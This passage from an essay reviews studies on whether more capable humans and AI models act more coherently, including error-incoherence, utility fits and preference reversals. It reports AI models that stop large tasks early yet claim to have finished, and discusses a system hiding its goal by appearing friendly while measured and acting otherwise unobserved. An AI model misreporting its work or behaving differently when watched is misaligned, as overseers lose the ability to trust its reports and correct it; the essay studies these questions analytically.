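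The average efficiency index was 0.881, almost the same as that of the girl with the juice and crisps. Participants with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, and those with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. Older participants scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 even though they faced 50 choices, and having more choices makes a contradiction more likely.

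Consistency also went with success outside the experiment. Among 517 households, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had about 18% more wealth. Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education, occupation and family circumstances, and adding past income barely changed the estimate. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, but some other trait, such as patience with tedious tasks, could explain both the scores and the wealth.

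Among people, then, the more able groups were somewhat more consistent on these tests, the opposite of what Sohl-Dickstein's survey found. But the differences are small. If the average participant wasted 12% of the budget and education made a difference of 2.6 percentage points, even well-educated people must have wasted about a tenth.

People can also easily be highly consistent without choosing well. When Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their test on economics graduate students and lecturers, most picked all juice or all crisps every time because they knew this would keep them from violating GARP. They admitted that getting the snacks they liked came second. In the Dutch experiment, a person who always put every point into the same account would score a perfect 1, even though this often meant buying the more expensive of two equally likely payoffs. When Choi and colleagues used a stricter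 index that penalizes such choices, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

### Extending the trend beyond humans

The survey and the choice tests may both be right, because only the choice tests give everyone the same few options. The survey's participants considered each entity in its own life, where a more capable agent has many more options.

Better scores on a fixed test of coherence do not guarantee fewer conflicts in a mind that can do far more. As an invented example, suppose an infant can do 5 things and an adult can do 1,000. The infant has 10 pairs of actions that could conflict, and the adult has 499,500. If each of the infant's pairs has a 10% chance of conflicting, the infant will have about one conflict. If the adult is 1,000 times as reliable, so that each pair has only a 0.01% chance, the adult will still have about 50. The adult would look far more coherent on a test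 with a fixed number of pairs, but much less coherent to an observer counting contradictions over a whole day.

A mind with a million possible actions would have about a million times as many pairs as the adult, and would have to be a million times as reliable to keep its conflicts down to 50. But even 5,000 conflicts could matter very little to something with a million options. Its reliability would also depend on how it works, and we can't learn that from the animals and people in these studies. They all have evolved bodies, most of their choices concerned food, nests or small sums of money, and none of them had to keep to a plan for a year in the experiments.

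Trends can also stop within the range that researchers have studied. Between the ages of 7 and 11, the average number of violations fell from 4.3 to 2.1, or by about 0.55 per year. The university students, who were about 21, still averaged 2.0 violations, although the children's trend, if extended, would have reached zero at about age 15.

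## Whether more capable AI systems are more coherent

AI models are a second source of minds at many levels of capability. Developers release the same design in several sizes, and researchers can put one question to each size hundreds of times. The results conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not reliably more consistent. In the best-known study of AI models' preferences, those of larger models contradicted each other less, though later tests revealed contradictions the study had missed.

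### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues tested the hot mess theory by examining how models fail. If a model attempts the same task many times, its error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

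error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely random.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests. If it passes a given test in a fraction p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table shows the averages of these over the ten tests for four invented models.

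| Invented model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same eight tests and fails the other two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 80% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Passes each test in 99% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Is broken and fails every test every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top two models fail equally often. Hägele and colleagues would compare the first model's repeated failures to those of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second model's scattered failures to industrial accidents.

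The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by mid-2025 and much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

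### Longer reasoning, less consistent failures

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every kind of task. It also rose with the number of actions a model took while repairing software.

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought this was trivially true, because models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. But a model can make more mistakes without a larger share of them being random. If the second model in the table took harder tests and passed each only 40% of the time, its error would triple to 0.60 and its error-incoherence would halve to 0.40.

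Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question and found that those with longer-than-usual reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation: for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support almost any of them. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models. That is possible for multiple-choice questions, but it is a less natural explanation for the software repairs, where the model has no list of answers to choose from.

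A more likely reason is that small deviations add up unless something corrects them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lost track of the state of a problem while reasoning step by step. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. Even if the rate stayed at 3.1%, a model would get through 100 steps without an error only about 4% of the time.

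Error correction reduces incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would lower the error-incoherence of a model with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 from 0.80 to 0.50. Averaging is rarely possible for a system acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged. Longer reasoning also reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it allowed more mistakes to be corrected.

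### Mixed results for size

The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, which has models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but that trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

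Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random. They took this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently. Their critic objected that the smallest models missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so the result is little evidence about capable systems with the wrong goal.

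Hägele and colleagues have changed how they word these results. Their abstract on the ICLR conference site says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the current paper says that the models' *failures* do, and adopts the narrower term "error-incoherence". The accompanying blog post originally said that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence". The revised post says only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent, and describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Both versions of the abstract say that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings".

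One of the researchers defended that emphasis in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He said that two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence clearly linked greater intelligence to more incoherence. However, one of those two is the 2023 opinion survey, and the other is the imitation task, whose largest model had about 5 million parameters. The third kind, the only one that comes from full-sized language models, is mixed.

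### What error-incoherence leaves out

The main criticism is that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost never wrong, but it scores as extremely incoherent because at least 99.9% of its error is random. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. The last two rows of the table illustrate the same point with software tests.

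The researchers accepted the point about the broken model. They also agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. But they thought the nearly perfect model would be the safer kind, because if it ever pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ from one run to the next, and the runs would not work toward a common end. They added that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but make no real effort to control how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

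This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a description of rare failures, but it does not make the measure a test of premise 2, the claim that minds near the threshold can be expected to be incoherent. The man who gives up his novel every February is the standard example of human incoherence, yet his error-incoherence would be close to 0 because he fails in the same way each year.

The measure also compares the outcomes of separate attempts, so it can't distinguish a model that drifted during one attempt from a model that made an early random choice and stuck to it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes the second pattern in text that contains false statements. Variation between possible continuations decreases after an early slip, but the risk of error persists along the path the model has taken. According to the paper's title, such errors snowball faster in bigger models.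 An agent that chose a harmful goal at random and then pursued it steadily for a week would count as incoherent when separate attempts are compared, but it could still do harm throughout that week.

A commenter who defended the research argued that the measure still matters. A system with very general skills and the wrong goal would know how to get what it wanted and would have little reason to act at random, so its failures should look alike. Finding mostly random failures is therefore some evidence against that kind of system. The critic answered that a system hiding its goal would appear friendly while researchers were measuring it, so they could not use its mistakes on science questions to predict what it would do when nobody was checking.

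### Preferences that fit together

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

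They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The closer such a function comes to predicting a model's choices, the more nearly the model behaves as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

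Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on a general-knowledge test, and the fit improved steadily as scores rose. They also looked for circular preferences like those of the tenant with three flats. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

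To see whether models act on these preferences, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more often. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, but even the best of them named something else in a large minority of answers.

One result suggests that larger models also pick up a human form of incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay. The larger the model, the better a hyperbolic curve described its choices, as it does people's. Someone who discounts this way might value a sum A due in t months at A ÷ (1 + t). He would take $1,000 today over $1,500 next month, which is worth only $750 to him now. But he would choose $1,500 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, and then change his mind when the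 12 months were up. The man with the novel may have much the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future.

### Contradictions that pairwise choices miss

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail on slightly different ones. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and ranked seven versions of each from least to most desirable. In an invented example, a town library opens one day a week in the worst version and every day in the best. They compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers the one-day library to a new car park should also prefer a two-day library to that car park.

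Models nearly always recognized the better version when they saw two versions side by side, choosing it 97% of the time. Against the unrelated outcomes, however, only 59.5% of the sequences were free of reversals. Nor did larger models do better within the one family that came in three sizes:

| Model | Sequences without a reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
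| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Ajayi and colleagues found that letting a model reason helped more than making it bigger. They compared the same model with and without reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues, who found that failures become less consistent as reasoning lengthens, compared the same model's long and short attempts. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict.

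The test is severe because one dip in six steps fails the whole sequence. A pass rate of 59.5% could result from only about an 8% chance of a dip at each step, and the underlying choices mostly moved in the right direction. A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between versions, since it then never reverses itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80%, and its curves were notably flat. The results refute the idea that large models have a tidy ranking that carries over to new cases, but the models may still have a rough one.

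Other recent tests support this. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checked whether five models could rank violations of moral principles without contradiction, and 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a consistent ranking. In 8 of 30 comparisons, changing the order of presentation changed whether a set fitted. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, so a model that favoured whichever option came first would have looked indifferent in their data. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models about flights, flats and hotels in different ways, and the answers persistently disagreed. If they were consistent, a model's separate valuations of two flats would differ by the amount of money it gave as compensation for taking the worse one.

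Models' preferences are more consistent where people already agree on a ranking. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models had strongly consistent preferences among films. If the models favor critically acclaimed films, as the title indicates, much of that consistency may come from a century of reviews. Some models also have more stable preferences than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models weigh the short term against the long term, and found that rewording the scenario shifted some of them by more than 20 percentage points and barely moved others.

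Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation for the contradictions. They asked seven models to compare jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not account for the cycles they found. In many cases, a mixture of several rankings, each consistent by itself, predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

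A mixture of rankings can produce cycles, just as a group of voters can. Suppose a model draws equally often on three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Each answer follows a sensible ranking, but an agent that switched between the rankings from day to day would keep undoing its own work. The number of rankings needed did not fall steadily as model size increased. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, needed one for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes, while the similar-sized Qwen 3.6 needed nearly three for the dilemmas and one for jokes.

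### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A model's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does, even when they are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and confirmed that a utility function predicted 94.4% of choices it had not been fitted to. They also had the models write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

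Judges who did not know the stakes preferred the work a model did for an outcome it ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they were able to do better work. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the stakes sometimes mattered, but each model's own ranking had no detectable effect.

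A person who ranked outcomes clearly but worked equally hard for the best and the worst would seem to have opinions rather than goals. For the threshold inference, coherence means how far a system's actions support or undermine each other over time, and a list of choices between A and B captures little of that. The experiment is also limited, because a model may already be doing its best on a short essay or may regard the sponsor as fictional. In either case, we would learn little about a system working for weeks on something with real consequences.

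### Far above people and below the staff standard

According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI systems now prove major theorems, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Few people could do either. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it sets for its employees. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, explains that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Ordinary work also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

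AI systems' abilities are uneven even among the skills that benchmarks measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Fable 5.1's 167.

This unevenness complicates premise 3, the claim that far more capable minds are not near the threshold. The leading systems are far better than most people at mathematics, but they may be near or below the human level at keeping a varied project on course, which matters more for coherence. Most of the models in these studies are weaker still. The trends run from well below the human level to somewhere around it, so they can't show what happens far above it. Any incoherence in today's best systems also fits both readings, as the symmetry objection implies, because those systems are only just becoming able to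 do long projects.

Their behaviour on such projects does resemble human failings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that stop early on large tasks but report that they have finished. When asked whether they followed all the instructions, they typically admit at once that they did not. Like Salamon's comedian, they can identify the problem and still fail to act on it. The essay attributes this to "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than to a coherent hidden goal.

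These failures are systematic, since the models nearly always exaggerate their success rather than understate it. In Hägele and colleagues' terms they look like bias, although no single goal seems to lie behind them. The essay's author saw about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but expected it to persist on work that even experts find hard to check. If that is right, coherence depends heavily on what developers can measure and reward, and a model could become much more capable without becoming more coherent on work they cannot measure.

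### Minds trained on human text

Humans are a single lineage, and language models may not provide a second, independent case. They have no hormones or childhood and did not evolve, but they learn from text that people wrote, so their contradictions may be copies of ours. Ajayi and colleagues found that models reversed themselves most often on religion and personal freedom, about which people disagree deeply, and least often on questions about life and species. Chawla and colleagues note that models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many human raters who may also disagree.

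The copying can also produce coherence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew, and suspected that overlapping training text was the reason. A larger model may have more consistent preferences simply because it more accurately reproduces the rankings most writers share. The increasingly human pattern of discounting also fits this explanation.

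Testing many models does not remove the problem. If the results of 23 models had a pairwise correlation of 0.8 because of their shared training text, their average would be about as informative as that of 1.2 independent models. The same problem applies to Neanderthals, because any incoherence they had might have come from an ancestor they shared with us.

The evidence does not depend entirely on human text. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to follow a mathematical procedure without any human writing, and the models' errors still became more random with size. In Redwood Research's account, the habit of overstating success probably comes more from how developers grade difficult work than from human text. Better evidence would come from systems of many sizes that learned a wide range of long tasks with little human text. A chess program uses little human text, but it performs only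 one task.
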